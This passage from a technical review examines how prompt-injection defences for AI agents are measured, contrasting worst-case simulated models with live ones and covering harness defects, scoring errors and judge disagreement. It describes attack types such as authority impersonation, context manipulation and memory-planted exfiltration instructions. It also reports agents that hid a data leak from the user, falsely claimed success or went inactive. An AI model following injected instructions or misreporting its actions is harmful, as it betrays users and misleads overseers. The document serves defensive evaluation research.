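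But a defence that sits outside the model can still be ineffective. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and the central idea of CaMeL to agents that run shell commands, and found no measurable improvement in security from either. This finding applies only to those adaptations. *Sapien* suggests a possible reason for it, that a policy can tightly restrict a tool that sends money but not one that runs arbitrary code.

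The evidence therefore supports a fairly narrow advantage for a well-designed gate. It can make searching for more persuasive wording useless to an attacker, which no model-side defence in these studies managed. It doesn't stop the attacker from looking for permitted actions that do harm, and few studies have tested that search thoroughly. Sapien's results show that such attacks exist even under detailed policies. They could be less common in practice than in that test, because real language-model checks will catch some of them, or more common, because real attackers can choose goals that the researchers didn't think of.

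## Why can a defence look more effective in simulation than it is?

The upper limits discussed so far all concern how often attacks still succeed with a defence in place. Someone deciding whether to install the defence also wants to know how much it reduces that rate. A test against a worst-case oracle can give a correct upper limit but a very inaccurate estimate of the reduction, because the reduction depends on how often attacks would succeed against the live model without the defence.

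### Remaining risk and reduction

Let A₀ be the attack success rate (ASR) without a defence and A_d the rate with it. The remaining risk is A_d. Testers express the reduction either in percentage points or as a share of the original rate:

absolute reduction = A₀ − A_d

relative reduction = (A₀ − A_d) / A₀

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that control robots, uses the absolute version, while a claim that a filter cuts attacks by 78% uses the relative one.

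The oracle inequality gives an upper bound only on A_d. An oracle's A₀ is usually 100% by construction, as in Fokou's test of Shield, while a live model's A₀ can be lower. If the oracle's ASR falls from 100% to 22%, a live model's ASR with the defence is at most 22%, but its reduction could be as large as 100 percentage points, zero, or negative. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, found that a defence that adds delimiters to the prompt lowered one agent's ASR and raised another's, which is a negative reduction.

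### A filter against 100 attacks

An invented example shows how large the gap can be. A tester has 100 attacks. Eighty are overrides, which simply order the model to drop its instructions, and the other 20 falsely claim to come from someone in authority. An input filter stops 95% of the overrides but only 10% of the authority claims. The live model never obeys the overrides but obeys 68% of the authority claims.

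| Expected successful attacks | Overrides (80) | Authority claims (20) | Total (100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle, no filter | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Oracle, with filter | 4 | 18 | 22 |
| Live model, no filter | 0 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| Live model, with filter | 0 | 12.2 | 12.2 |

The upper bound holds, since the live model's ASR with the filter is 12.2%, below the oracle's 22%. But the filter cuts the oracle's ASR by 78% and the live model's by only 10%. Of the 78 attacks that the filter stops in the simulation, 76 are overrides, which would fail against the live model even without the filter. Out of 1,000 attacks in the same proportions, the filter would prevent 780 successes in the simulation but only about 14 against the live model.

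The same arithmetic works for any filter of this kind. Let nᵢ be the number of attacks of type i, oᵢ the share that the live model obeys, and bᵢ the share that the filter stops. If, within each type, the filter is no more likely to stop the attacks that the model would obey, then

relative reduction = Σ nᵢoᵢbᵢ / Σ nᵢoᵢ

For an oracle, every oᵢ is 1, so the simulated reduction is an average of the two block rates, 95% and 10%, weighted by how many attacks of each type the tester wrote. The live reduction averages the same two rates, but weights them by how many attacks of each type would have worked without the defence.

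The simulation can also understate the filter's benefit. If a live model obeyed the overrides and ignored the authority claims, the filter would cut successful attacks by 95%, compared with 78% for the oracle. The simulation exaggerates the benefit only when the filter is best at stopping the attacks that the model already resists.

That is probably common, because developers of filters and of models both learn from well-known attacks. *AttriGuard* (2026) proposes a defence of that name and compares it with others on AgentDojo. In its tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash without any defence fell for only 1.5% of attacks that told it to ignore its earlier instructions, but about 33% of attacks that impersonated the user. The gap was smaller for Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weights model, which fell for 11.3% of the first kind and 19% to 22% of the impersonations. The researchers suspect that attacks of the first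 kind have become common in the training data of recent proprietary models. They recommend that testers take a model's own robustness into account when they measure what a defence adds.

The 78% figure is still useful because it describes how well the filter would protect an operator who switched to a model that obeyed every attack, but it doesn't measure what the filter adds to the model in use.

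### A calibrated mock compared with a live model

The 0% and 68% in the example are real rates from *Poisoning the Watchtower*, in which Pandey and Bhujang tested a language model as an assistant to security analysts. Such an assistant reads logs, which are records of network activity. An attacker can write part of a log by sending traffic, because the server records details such as the web address requested or the username tried. The injected text is therefore part of the evidence the assistant has to judge.

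The May 2026 study covered 48 conditions, one for each combination of four kinds of attack, four levels of defence and three tasks. In each condition, GPT-4o-mini read 200 synthetic logs, of which 120 recorded an intrusion attempt and carried an injection. The model had no tools, so it could do harm only through what it wrote. An attack succeeded if the model labelled the intrusion benign, left it out of a summary or played it down, or advised against any action.

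The four kinds of attack were direct overrides, false claims of authority, context manipulation and obfuscation. Context manipulation imitates the structure of the surrounding text, for example to make a log appear to end early with a verdict attached. Obfuscated attacks, which look like encoded text, never succeeded. Direct overrides never succeeded on the labelling task and had a success rate of at most 15% on the others. The table gives the success rates on live models for false claims of authority and context manipulation.

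| Defence | Labelling: authority | Labelling: context | Summaries: authority | Summaries: context | Advice: authority | Advice: context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68% | 17% | 49% | 96% | 34% | 39% |
| Structured prompt | 15% | 17% | 44% | 75% | 11% | 37% |
| Structured prompt and keyword scrubber | 22% | 22% | 35% | 27% | 21% | 8% |
| Structured prompt and constrained output | 33% | 16% | 24% | 38% | 20% | 10% |

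The structured prompt puts tags around each field of the log and tells the model that the contents are untrusted. The scrubber replaces suspicious phrases before the model reads them. Constrained output limits the answer to a few fixed labels or sentences.

Pandey and Bhujang then ran the same 48 conditions on their calibrated mock, which made the same decision every time it met the same log, attack and defence. The live results bore little resemblance to its predictions:

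| Task | Correlation, mock and live | Mean absolute error, mock | Mean absolute error, predicting zero everywhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labelling | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Summaries | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Advice | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.13 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the mock's rates rose and fell exactly in line with the live ones across a task's 16 conditions. The mean absolute error is the average gap between the mock's rates and the live ones, so on labelling the mock was wrong by 30 percentage points on average. The last column is derived from the study's live results but doesn't appear in the study itself. Predicting that every attack would always fail would have been more accurate than the mock on all three tasks, though only barely on summaries.

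Two of the mock's errors would make a defence look more effective than it is. One was its prediction that, with no defence, direct overrides would succeed 92% of the time at labelling, when the live rate was 0%. The older studies behind the mock had found overrides to be strong attacks. A defence that stopped overrides in the mock would therefore seem to prevent much harm, even though these attacks never succeeded on the live model.

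The mock also made an error on context manipulation. Without a defence, it predicted a 95% success rate for summaries, close to the live rate of 96%. But it underestimated how often these attacks still worked once a defence was in place, especially when the model had to choose between ready-made summaries. Because the undefended rates were nearly the same, the mock overstated the reduction from a defence by about as many points as it understated the remaining success rate.

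The live test also produced a result that few people would have programmed into a simulation. On labelling, authority claims succeeded 15% of the time against the structured prompt alone but 33% when the output was constrained as well. With 120 attacks in each condition, that difference is too large to attribute to chance. Pandey and Bhujang point out that constraining the output doesn't stop the model from reading the claim and treating it as true. They suggest that restricting the choice of answers then led to more "benign" decisions, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation. The average success rate over all attacks and tasks hides the increase, because it falls steadily from 26.6% with no defence to 17.3%, 13.2% and finally 11.8% with constrained output.

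This study is not evidence against worst-case oracles, because its mock was not an upper bound. Live attacks sometimes succeeded more often than the mock predicted. An oracle that recognised all four kinds of attack would not have understated the remaining risk, but it would have exaggerated the benefit of stopping overrides slightly more than the mock did, because it would have started from 100% instead of 92%.

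The study also tested only one live model, which was already old in 2026. It used synthetic logs and attackers who could not react to the results. A mock with other rates, or a different live model, could show a smaller or larger gap. Pandey and Bhujang recommend using mocks to debug software and generate hypotheses, and repeating the live runs whenever the model or the prompt changes.

### Why rankings can reverse

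Simulation affects different families of defence differently, so it can change which defence ranks first. An oracle ignores warnings and markings, so a model-side defence appears to do nothing. A filter gets credit for every attack it stops, including those the live model would have ignored.

A structured prompt could replace the filter in the example of the 100 invented attacks. We assume it would cut the rate at which the live model follows authority claims from 68% to 15%, as it did in the labelling task.

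| Defence | Oracle's ASR | Live model's ASR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 13.6% |
| Input filter | 22% | 12.2% |
| Structured prompt | 100% | 3.0% |

A tester who used only the worst-case simulated model would choose the filter and reject the defensive prompt, even though the prompt was four times better than the filter on this live model against these attacks.

The live results in *INFUSE* suggest that this can happen with real defences. *INFUSE* compared five defences on agents that run shell commands, using 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents had proved especially vulnerable. Without a defence, 58.2% of the attacks succeeded. Explicit instructions to resist injections reduced this to 14.3%, and typed delimiters around everything the agent read reduced it to 25.7%. Two external guard models, trained to classify unsafe chat, reduced it only to about 44%. The study did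 not use an oracle, but with one, the instructions and the delimiters would both have an ASR of 100%. The guards lowered the live success rate, so they must have stopped some attacks, and they would therefore rank first under the oracle.

A similar distortion affects gates and other checks on an agent's actions. Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, recorded what stopped each of 900 live attacks on 15 combinations of agent software and model:

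| Outcome | Share of attacks |
| --- | --- |
| The model refused, or did only the harmless part of the task | 50.11% |
| The model started on the attack and then stopped by itself | 13.78% |
| The agent software blocked the attack after the model had complied | 9.11% |
| The attack succeeded | 27.00% |

The agent software determined the outcome only in the 325 attacks that the model carried through, and it blocked 82 of them, or about 25%. If it would also have blocked 25% of the attacks that the model stopped, it would stop about 25% of all attacks in an oracle test, instead of 9%. That assumption may be wrong, since the attacks that models refuse could be easier or harder to block than the rest. But the calculation shows how a check that attacks seldom reach on a live system can block many more of them in simulation.

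A simulated ranking of defences can't be right for every live model, because the ranking differs from one live model to another. *AttriGuard* compared defences on two live models under four fixed attacks. The defences included MELON, which reruns the agent with a different request, and sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.

| Model | ASR, no defence | ASR, MELON | ASR, sandwiching |
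| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.89% | 0.26% | 15.19% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.48% | 10.46% | 7.46% |

The two models are about equally vulnerable without a defence, but MELON works far better than sandwiching on Gemini, while sandwiching works better on Llama. An oracle that gives one ranking for all models can match at most one of these results.

Even on a single model, how defences rank can depend on the attacks used. When GPT-4o-mini summarised logs in Pandey and Bhujang's experiment, the keyword scrubber did better than constrained output against context manipulation (27% against 38%) but worse against authority claims (35% against 24%). A tester who wrote mostly context-manipulation attacks would therefore recommend the scrubber, even though it does worse against authority claims.

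The oracle's ranking may still be worth trusting. It places model-side defences low, which fits an attacker who keeps rewriting the text until the model obeys, and the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues showed that such attackers often succeed. An operator who expects determined attackers may reasonably prefer a gate that does well against an oracle to a prompt that does well in a live test with a fixed list of attacks. But the operator can't quote the reduction measured with the oracle as the gate's current benefit.

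In their live tests, Zhao and colleagues ran their two-layer defence with only one model, GPT-5.3-Codex. They say that more models would be needed to determine how much of the result came from the policy and how much from the model.

### What simulation hides about utility

A tester can count a filter's false positives without a live agent by running the filter on harmless documents. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports false positives on 5.7% of legitimate retrievals for its full set of defences, mostly where the content resembled instructions, as technical documentation often does. But the harm from a false positive depends on whether the agent can still finish its task, which a worst-case simulated model can't show because it has no legitimate task.

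An oracle also can't become less active when a defence is added, whereas some live agents resist attacks because they have largely stopped acting. Bounite and Iklassov tested a defence that adds instructions to the prompt, using agents built from open-weights models. On the agent where the defence lowered the ASR most, 69% of the attacks it stopped ended without any tool calls. The benchmark records these as failed attacks. Averaged over repeated runs, the share of runs in which the agents used tools fell by 20 to 52 percentage points on the three models tested most thoroughly. Some of that inaction may be appropriate in a run that contains an attack, but an agent that does nothing also fails to complete the user's task.

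Two defences with the same ASR can therefore leave the user with very different results. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) examined how a defended model handled inputs that had hijacked an undefended one. With SecAlign, a training-based defence, the model handled 54.0% of these inputs correctly as data and ignored 36.6%. With DefensiveTokens, another defence, it handled 26.8% correctly and ignored 60.3%. ASR counts both outcomes as successful defence, so in the vendor-checklist case it would not distinguish an assistant that processes the checklist without obeying the hidden comment from one that skips part of the document.

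Training can also teach a model to react to superficial features of an attack. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that when a prompt contained two harmless tasks in a row, models trained to resist injection often refused the second just because of its position, in some tests up to 90% of the time. Adding one word that is common in attacks raised refusals of harmless requests by 40% to 50%. A simulated model would show these reactions only if its programmer already knew about them.

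A defence's effect on task performance also differs between models. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026), a study of language models that detect phishing websites, concludes that a stronger defence is practical mainly for capable models, where it does little harm to judgments of legitimate sites. In *INFUSE*, the instructions that worked best against attacks reduced the share of tasks completed by 16.9 percentage points on Gemma 3 12B but raised it by 42.4 points on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

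Improvements of this kind often have little to do with security. *AttriGuard* describes two examples from AgentDojo runs without attacks. IPIGuard, which plans the order of tool calls in advance, raised Gemini's task completion from 57.6% to 73.9%, partly because it stopped the model from pausing to ask the user what time it was. A version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist injections completed 78.3% of tasks, compared with 59.8% for the original, largely because it made fewer formatting errors, such as leaving out a closing brace.

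## Can tests on live models mislead as well?

With a live model, testers can observe whether the model obeys injected instructions instead of having to assume it. But they still have to write the code that plants the injected text, supplies the files and databases, and decides whether an attack succeeded. Mistakes in this code can produce a believable attack success rate (ASR) that has little to do with the model or the defence.

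In September 2026, Shaw audited a benchmark of 43 indirect injection attacks and its harness, the code that runs and scores each scenario. Shaw found four defects, none of which produced an obviously wrong number.

### Four silent defects

The harness failed to deliver 39 of the 43 attacks. Each scenario had a free-text field for where the injected text should go, but the code recognised only four exact phrases. If the field contained anything else, the harness planted nothing, gave no warning and still counted the run as an attack. In those runs the agent saw only the default content of a shared environment, so the benchmark mostly tested one crude injection repeatedly.

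The second defect was that the harness scored an attack as successful whenever the agent used a tool that the attacker wanted it to use, whatever the arguments. In the vendor-checklist case, the user's task and the theft both need a database query, so an agent that ran the user's query and ignored the hidden comment would count as hijacked.

Shaw measured the effect by scoring the same 258 recorded attack runs both ways. The runs came from two models, with and without defences. Scoring by tool name alone gave an ASR of 21.7%, or 56 runs. Checking the arguments as well gave 1.2%, or three runs, which means the other 53 were false alarms.

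A general formula explains why the error was so large:

measured ASR = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Here p is the true ASR, s is the share of real successes that the scorer catches, and f is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. In these runs s was 1 and f was 53/255, or 20.8%. When p is small, most of the reported ASR comes from the second term. A scorer that miscounted only 2% of the failed attacks would still have reported 3.1%, more than double the true rate. Scoring errors therefore matter most for models that resist nearly all attacks.

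The third defect made defences look more obstructive than they were. All the scenarios shared a few emails, a few files and one database table, so some legitimate tasks referred to files that didn't exist. When the agent failed such a task, or a model couldn't write a valid tool call, the harness recorded that the defence had rejected a legitimate action. The clue was a high false-rejection rate in runs with no defence. In Shaw's own runs, excluding such failures lowered the rate from 10.3% to 6.7%.

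This error had also led an earlier report to describe Gemma 4 12B as unable to use tools, with a false-rejection rate of 100%. But when given ten trivial tasks, the model wrote valid tool calls in all ten. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B failed all ten, and Shaw lists its security as unmeasurable because an agent that can't act will have a low ASR with or without a defence.

Finally, the old harness saved only percentages. It kept no record of tool calls, arguments or blocked actions, so nobody could find the other three defects from the results. The statistics were also weaker, because the code rebuilt its counts from rounded percentages and never actually computed a headline p-value.

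### What the corrected harness found

Shaw's replacement harness does not run scenarios that can't measure anything. Every scenario has its own mailbox, files and database, so the legitimate task is possible and one run can't affect the next. Each scenario also specifies the exact address where the text is injected, such as a file path or a database column, and the run stops if that address doesn't exist.

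Before a run, the harness also rejects any attack placed where the user's task would never lead the agent, and any goal that requires a missing tool or column. The success condition applies to the arguments of a single executed call. The harness saves a full record of each run, including this condition, so other researchers can rescore the run without paying for the model again.

The old harness reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 62.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, but none of the 43 attacks succeeded with the new one. The model reached the injected text in 41 of them and completed the legitimate part of the task in 72%, so neither failure to reach the text nor general incompetence explains why every attack failed. GPT-5.6 Terra, a frontier model, had an ASR of 2.3% (one attack in 43) without any defence. In that case, it sent the data to the attacker and told the user only that the task was complete.

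The drop from 62.8% to 0% does not measure the effect of the defects alone, because the attacks changed as well. The old figure came mostly from the one crude injection, while the new figure came from 43 subtler, multi-step attacks. Llama may have obeyed the crude injection some of the time, but the old harness kept no records that could show whether it did. Shaw claims only that the reported vulnerability does not appear in a valid test, not that the model is safe.

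The audit also has only one author and covers only one benchmark, with five tools and no adaptive attacks. It shows that such defects can go unnoticed, but not how common they are. Shaw suggests checking other published benchmarks for them.

### When attacks fail without a defence

GPT-5.6 Terra's low ASR creates a different problem, because it leaves few successful attacks for a defence to prevent. If the undefended ASR is 2.3%, a defence can reduce it by at most 2.3 percentage points. This floor effect also made Fokou's live runs uninformative.

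Shaw tested three defences on this model. One of them, which gives the agent only the tools that the request seems to need, stopped the one attack that had succeeded. Another, a second model that judges each tool call, stopped nothing and raised the false-rejection rate from 7.7% to 11.5%. They differ in security by one attack, which could easily be chance. The difference in false rejections is also small, but the runs used to measure it did give the defences chances to make errors.

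A low ASR without a defence may mean that the attacks were weak rather than that the model is robust, as Nasr and colleagues showed with an adaptive search on GPT-5 Mini.

A low attack success rate (ASR) may also mean that the agent never saw the attack. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Claude Haiku had an ASR of 0%. When the injection was in the first tool result, Haiku made no tool call in 9 of 20 runs, so it couldn't have read the injected text. In the other 11, it called at least one tool and didn't carry out the attack, so only those runs are possible evidence of resistance.

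Agents can still miss an attack placed where an expert expects them to go. In *Mobile Probe*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three agents that operate phone apps by reading the screen. When an expert chose the locations, the agents missed the injected text in 12.0% to 22.9% of tasks. A small model that was worse at navigating the apps missed it most often, so its poor navigation could be mistaken for security. When the researchers chose the location from each agent's own earlier route, the agents missed the text in 3.6% to 6.0% of tasks.

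Suppose two agents both have an attack success rate (ASR) of 10%, but one reads the injected text in every run and the other in only half. Counting only the runs in which the agent read the text, the success rates are 10% and 20%. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) therefore labels a run inconclusive if the agent never encountered the attack and gave no security warning. The overall ASR is useful to an operator who wants to know how often attacks succeed in normal use, but it doesn't show how the model responds to the attacks it reads.

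An attack can also fail because the system lacks the tools to carry it out. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) reports a small pilot in which one configuration offered the agent only about 2.4 tools per task. Its ASR was zero in 108 runs, largely because the tools the attacker needed were usually missing. Limiting the tools does protect the system, but the protection depends on what chooses them. In a separate test, a language model chose the tools, and a malicious tool whose description included an instruction to select it got onto the list in all 39 tasks.

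### Refused, ignored, failed or blocked

Even when the injected text reaches the model, an attack can fail in four ways.

| What happened | In the vendor-checklist case | What it suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model refused | The assistant reports the hidden comment and declines to follow it | The model resists this attack |
| The model ignored it | The assistant completes the checklist and never mentions the comment | The model may be resistant, or the text may not have caught its attention |
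| The attempt failed | The assistant tries to email the bank details but writes an invalid tool call | The model obeyed, and a more capable one might succeed |
| The defence blocked it | The assistant proposes the email and the gate denies it | The gate stops this call |

If a model ignored the injected text, a tester should try more prominent wording. If the model tried to follow the text but failed because it made mistakes, the operator should expect the risk to rise after an upgrade to a more capable model.

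A refusal can mislead testers because the injection may not have caused it. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) collected hidden instructions that people had planted on the code-sharing site GitHub and replayed them offline on five models. Four models never carried out an instruction, while one small, fast model did so in about a fifth of cases. Some refusals persisted after the researchers removed the hidden text, apparently because of something in the visible content. Running each case with and without the injection shows which refusals the attack caused.

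A defence can appear to work on a live model because the model is too incompetent to carry out the attack. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested a defence that encodes untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. On Llama 3 8B, it cut the attack success rate from 29.87% to 0.08%. But the model often couldn't decode the text and gave meaningless replies, so it couldn't do the user's task either.

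*The Agent in the Middle* (2026) found a milder version of this in three coding agents that relayed attacks on websites. Of 44 harmful outcomes possible in a baseline test, 38 to 40 were still possible through each agent. Execution errors explained the differences between the agents, and similar errors disrupted legitimate tasks. The researchers saw no sign that any agent was better at rejecting malicious requests.

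A tester has to decide in advance how to count an attempt that fails in this way. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, code checks whether the attack achieved its goal, and a language model can also identify runs in which the agent followed the attacker but wasn't capable enough to finish. Counting those runs is sensible when measuring susceptibility, but a tester measuring actual damage would leave them out.

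*The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026) sorts 1,200 live attacks, in which one agent sent malicious requests to another, by outcome. The target model refused or did only the safe part of the request in 50.8% of runs. The agent software blocked the attack in 19.5%, the attack was partly carried out in 1.4%, and it succeeded in 28.3%. But the first category combines refusing with ignoring, and the "partly carried out" category includes two runs in which the model provider rejected the login. Han also cites work suggesting that most failed attacks are ignored rather than refused.

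### When two judges read the same run

A human or automated judge has to categorise each run, which adds another source of error. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons between attack success rates rest on unlike quantities or poor measurements. One cause they identify is a gap between what the tester means by success and what the judge detects.

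The size of this gap depends on the outcome. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek's open-source agent software with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. The study combined 16 kinds of content, two formats and 35 attacker goals, and presented each combination in 13 ways, for a total of 14,560 runs. It replaced the tools that could do harm with imitations that only recorded the calls. The recorded runs were assessed both by a set of fixed rules and by a language model that read the whole run.

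| Verdict | Rule-based judge | Language-model judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack fully succeeded | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Agent partly complied | 2.0% | 7.3% |
| Either of these | 7.6% | 12.6% |

The judges nearly agree on full success but differ by a factor of more than three on partial compliance. Much of that gap may come from how they define partial compliance. For attacks that require a tool call, the rules count a call with a wrong argument. The language model also counts other signs that the injection changed the agent's behaviour. A tester who reports "influence" instead of "success" could therefore get either 7.6% or 12.6% from the same runs, depending on the judge.

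Similar totals can also hide disagreements about particular attacks. For obfuscated attacks, the rules counted 13.6% of runs as full successes, while the language model counted about 9%. Ying and colleagues suggest that some runs met the rules' mechanical criterion even though the agent hadn't fully complied.

The total also mixes very different kinds of harm. Three of the 35 goals required the agent only to output a particular string, and the rest required a sensitive action such as a payment. The language-model judge marked the attack as successful in 35.7% of runs with output goals and 2.5% of runs with action goals. The output goals made up about 9% of the runs but more than half of the full successes. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) recommends separating changes in the model's response, changes in the agent's plan or action, and verified harm to the system.

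Agent Security Bench, another benchmark, counts an attack as successful once the agent calls a harmful tool. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) found that 5% to 28% of these successes also included a refusal. The benchmark's score is right if the call itself does the damage, because a later refusal doesn't prevent it, but the score is too high as a measure of whether the agent was willing to continue.

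In Han's study, a language model judged all 1,200 runs twice and gave the same verdict on 92.4% of them. People decided the remaining 91. This agreement shows only that the judge was consistent, since it could make the same mistake twice. Han also acknowledges that the same model powered the attacking agent.

### Laboratory tasks and changing conditions

A well-built harness with an accurate judge can still give the wrong impression of a real product. Cui and colleagues compared seven standard laboratory tasks, such as classifying text, with 30 applications that people had built on ChatGPT. They tested every combination of these 37 tasks, 185 injected tasks and 21 ways of wording the attack, for a total of 143,745 queries per model. On Llama 3 8B, the mean ASR was 11.86% for the laboratory tasks and 32.04% for the real applications, with a maximum of 65.95% for the most vulnerable application.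 The other two models in the main experiment, Mixtral and GPT-4o-mini, were also more vulnerable in the real applications.

The researchers suggest that a narrow task, such as correcting grammar, keeps the model on that task. In an application that answers almost any request, an injected task looks like a second request from the user. Defences reduced the gap in attack success rate (ASR) between laboratory tasks and real applications but didn't close it. Averaged over the defences tested on Llama, the ASR was 4.13% for laboratory tasks and 14.72% for real applications.

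"Real applications" means published system prompts that the researchers ran themselves, not the live products. The tests involved no tools, and GPT-4o-mini judged the results. Some of the injected tasks were harmless, such as checking grammar. When an application is very general, it can be unclear whether such a task falls outside the application's purpose, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge for one example. The comparison is good evidence that laboratory tasks can understate vulnerability, but the threefold gap may not apply to current agents.

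The file format can matter as much as the task. Ying and colleagues hid instructions in invisible characters. According to the rule-based judge, none of the 455 attacks fully succeeded when the agent received a plain-text version of the content, but 116 did when the researchers built an actual file and extracted its content. A tester who used only plain text would have concluded that this method was harmless.

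Live conditions can also change between runs. Han tested a short label marking a message as coming through a channel for other agents. In runs from different days, the label appeared to cut the ASR from 73% to 49% on one agent and from 68% to 32% on another. When Han ran the tests with and without the label on the same day in mixed order, the drops were much smaller, from 83% to 77% and from 63% to 50%. With 30 runs per condition, neither drop was statistically significant. The label may well help, but part of the original effect could have come from unannounced model updates or other changes in the environment.

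### Using the oracle to check the harness

A worst-case oracle can't show how a live model behaves, but it can help check the test harness. With no defence in place, an oracle should succeed at every attack it recognises. It should open the vendor checklist, obey the hidden comment and send the email. If the harness records a failure instead, the comment may be missing, the email tool may not work, or the success condition may be wrong. An undefended oracle's guaranteed 100% is uninformative about a defence, but it is useful here because any lower score reveals a fault in the harness.

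Shaw's inspection of each scenario before the run and AgentDojo's trial runs of the attacker's tasks look for some of the same faults. An oracle run would also check the whole path from the planted text to the final score.

This check can fail if the scoring is too generous. In the benchmark that Shaw audited, an oracle that also did the user's task could have run a legitimate database query and received credit for a successful attack, even though the harness had planted nothing. The remedy is to add a second stand-in that does the user's task and never obeys an injection. Without a defence, the attack success rate should be 100% for the oracle and 0% for the second stand-in. If the second stand-in can't finish the user's task, the problem is probably in the environment, because no defence is running that could have interfered.

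| Fault in a live test | Does an undefended oracle reveal it? | Another way to find it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The harness never plants the text | Yes, if scoring is correct | Search the model's input for the text |
| The attacker's goal is impossible | Yes | Check that the required tools and data exist |
| Scoring misses real successes | Yes | Read a sample of recorded runs |
| Scoring counts legitimate calls as attacks | No | Run the stand-in that never obeys |
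| The live agent never opens the document | No, if the oracle always opens it | Log exposure in the live runs |
| The live model can't use tools | No | Give it trivial tool tasks |
| The attacks are too weak | No | Search for stronger attacks on the live model |
| Conditions change between runs | No | Run the defended and undefended cases in mixed order |

The oracle mainly reveals faults in the harness, and most of the faults it misses involve the live model or the choice of attacks. If an undefended oracle succeeded at all 43 attacks and a live model at only one, the tester would know that the harness could deliver and score every attack, so the 42 failures must have come from what the live agent did. The records of those runs would show whether it refused, ignored the text, tried and failed, or never read it.

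## What live-model replication would support a claim of robustness?

An oracle test and a live test are comparable only if they use the same attacks, so a matched design runs each attack through both the oracle and the live model, with and without the defence.

### The four cells

Let O₀ and O_d be the oracle's attack success rates (ASR) without and with the defence, and L₀ and L_d the live model's. The vendor-checklist example, with three attacks and invented numbers, can illustrate all four rates. The gate in that example blocks emails to outside addresses but not checklist edits or writes to a shared folder.

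| | No gate | Gate | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle | O₀ = 83.3% | O_d = 50.0% | 33.3 points |
| Live model | L₀ = 46.7% | L_d = 16.7% | 30.0 points |
| Difference | 36.7 points | 33.3 points | 3.3 points |

O₀ is a check on the harness. It is below 100% here only because the assistant opens the page containing the third attack in only half of the runs, and a larger shortfall would point to a fault. O_d is the upper limit for any live model that meets the conditions of the bound. L₀ measures how vulnerable this live model is without a defence, and so how much a defence could prevent. L_d is the risk from these attacks that remains with the defence in place.

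O₀ − O_d is the share of trials in which the gate stops an obedient model. L₀ − L_d is the protection the gate adds for this live model. O₀ − L₀ covers the attacks that fail because of the live model's own behaviour, whether it refuses, overlooks the text or makes a mistake. O_d − L_d is the same quantity with the gate in place. If O_d − L_d is negative by more than chance would explain, one of the conditions the upper bound relies on must be false.

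The 3.3 points in the corner measure overlap. For a gate outside the model,

(O₀ − O_d) − (L₀ − L_d) = share of trials in which the gate would block the attack and the live model would not have obeyed it anyway

In this example, the overlap comes entirely from the email attack, which the gate always blocks and the model ignores 10% of the time. In the earlier example of a filter tested on 100 attacks, the overlap was 76.6 points, or nearly everything the filter stopped.

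Because an oracle ignores warnings and markings, all the evidence for a model-side defence has to come from the live row.

Aljumaily and colleagues have results for all four cells, but not with the same attacks. Their strictest gate cut the oracle's ASR by 77 points and the larger live model's by 78. In a matched design, a gate outside the model can't reduce a live model's ASR by more than it reduces the oracle's, except through sampling error. The reversal probably occurred because the oracle's attacker could try a whole library of attacks on each task, while the live model faced one fixed attack at a time.

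### What a zero can hide

*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026), a study of agents with long-term memory, reports several live results that looked like resistance but had other causes. In the first of four sessions, the agent reads a planted document that poses as a compliance memo and contains an instruction to copy outgoing emails to an outside address. The agent may save this instruction to memory. In the last session, the user asks for a status email. The attack succeeds if the agent sends an email to the outside address.

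An early trial of 21 models recorded no successful attacks in 210 runs, but the document store was empty, so no model had received the attack. Once Leong loaded the document, three Gemini models that had looked safe sent the email in 1, 5 and 10 of 10 runs. A replication therefore has to confirm that the model received the attack in every run.

Delivering the attacker's instruction to the agent is not enough if the user's task gives the agent no reason to act. GPT-5.4 saved the instruction in all 40 runs and never emailed the attacker, but the user had asked only for a draft, and GPT-5.4 sent no emails to anyone. When Leong supplied the content and asked the agent to send the email, the attack succeeded in all 20 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5, against which the attack had also failed in all 40 runs, sent the attacker a copy in 5 and 6 of 20 runs. The follow-up changed two things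 at once, and Leong wrote its prompt after seeing the earlier attacks fail. It still shows that some of the user's tasks should call for the kind of action the attacker wants.

The log should show how each attack failed, and success should be judged by the executed action and its arguments. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) classified failed attempts to make agents misuse resources. On both GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, only 50.7% of the failures were refusals, requests for confirmation or other responses to a safety concern. In the rest, the agent didn't use the resource, tried to use it and failed, or claimed a success that the logs didn't support.

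Complete logs also let other researchers check the result. Aljumaily and colleagues didn't keep the raw log of one calibration experiment and reconstructed its counts from printed percentages, so nobody can recalculate its statistics from the original samples. A useful record contains the model's full input, every proposed call with its arguments, the gate's decisions and the final reply.

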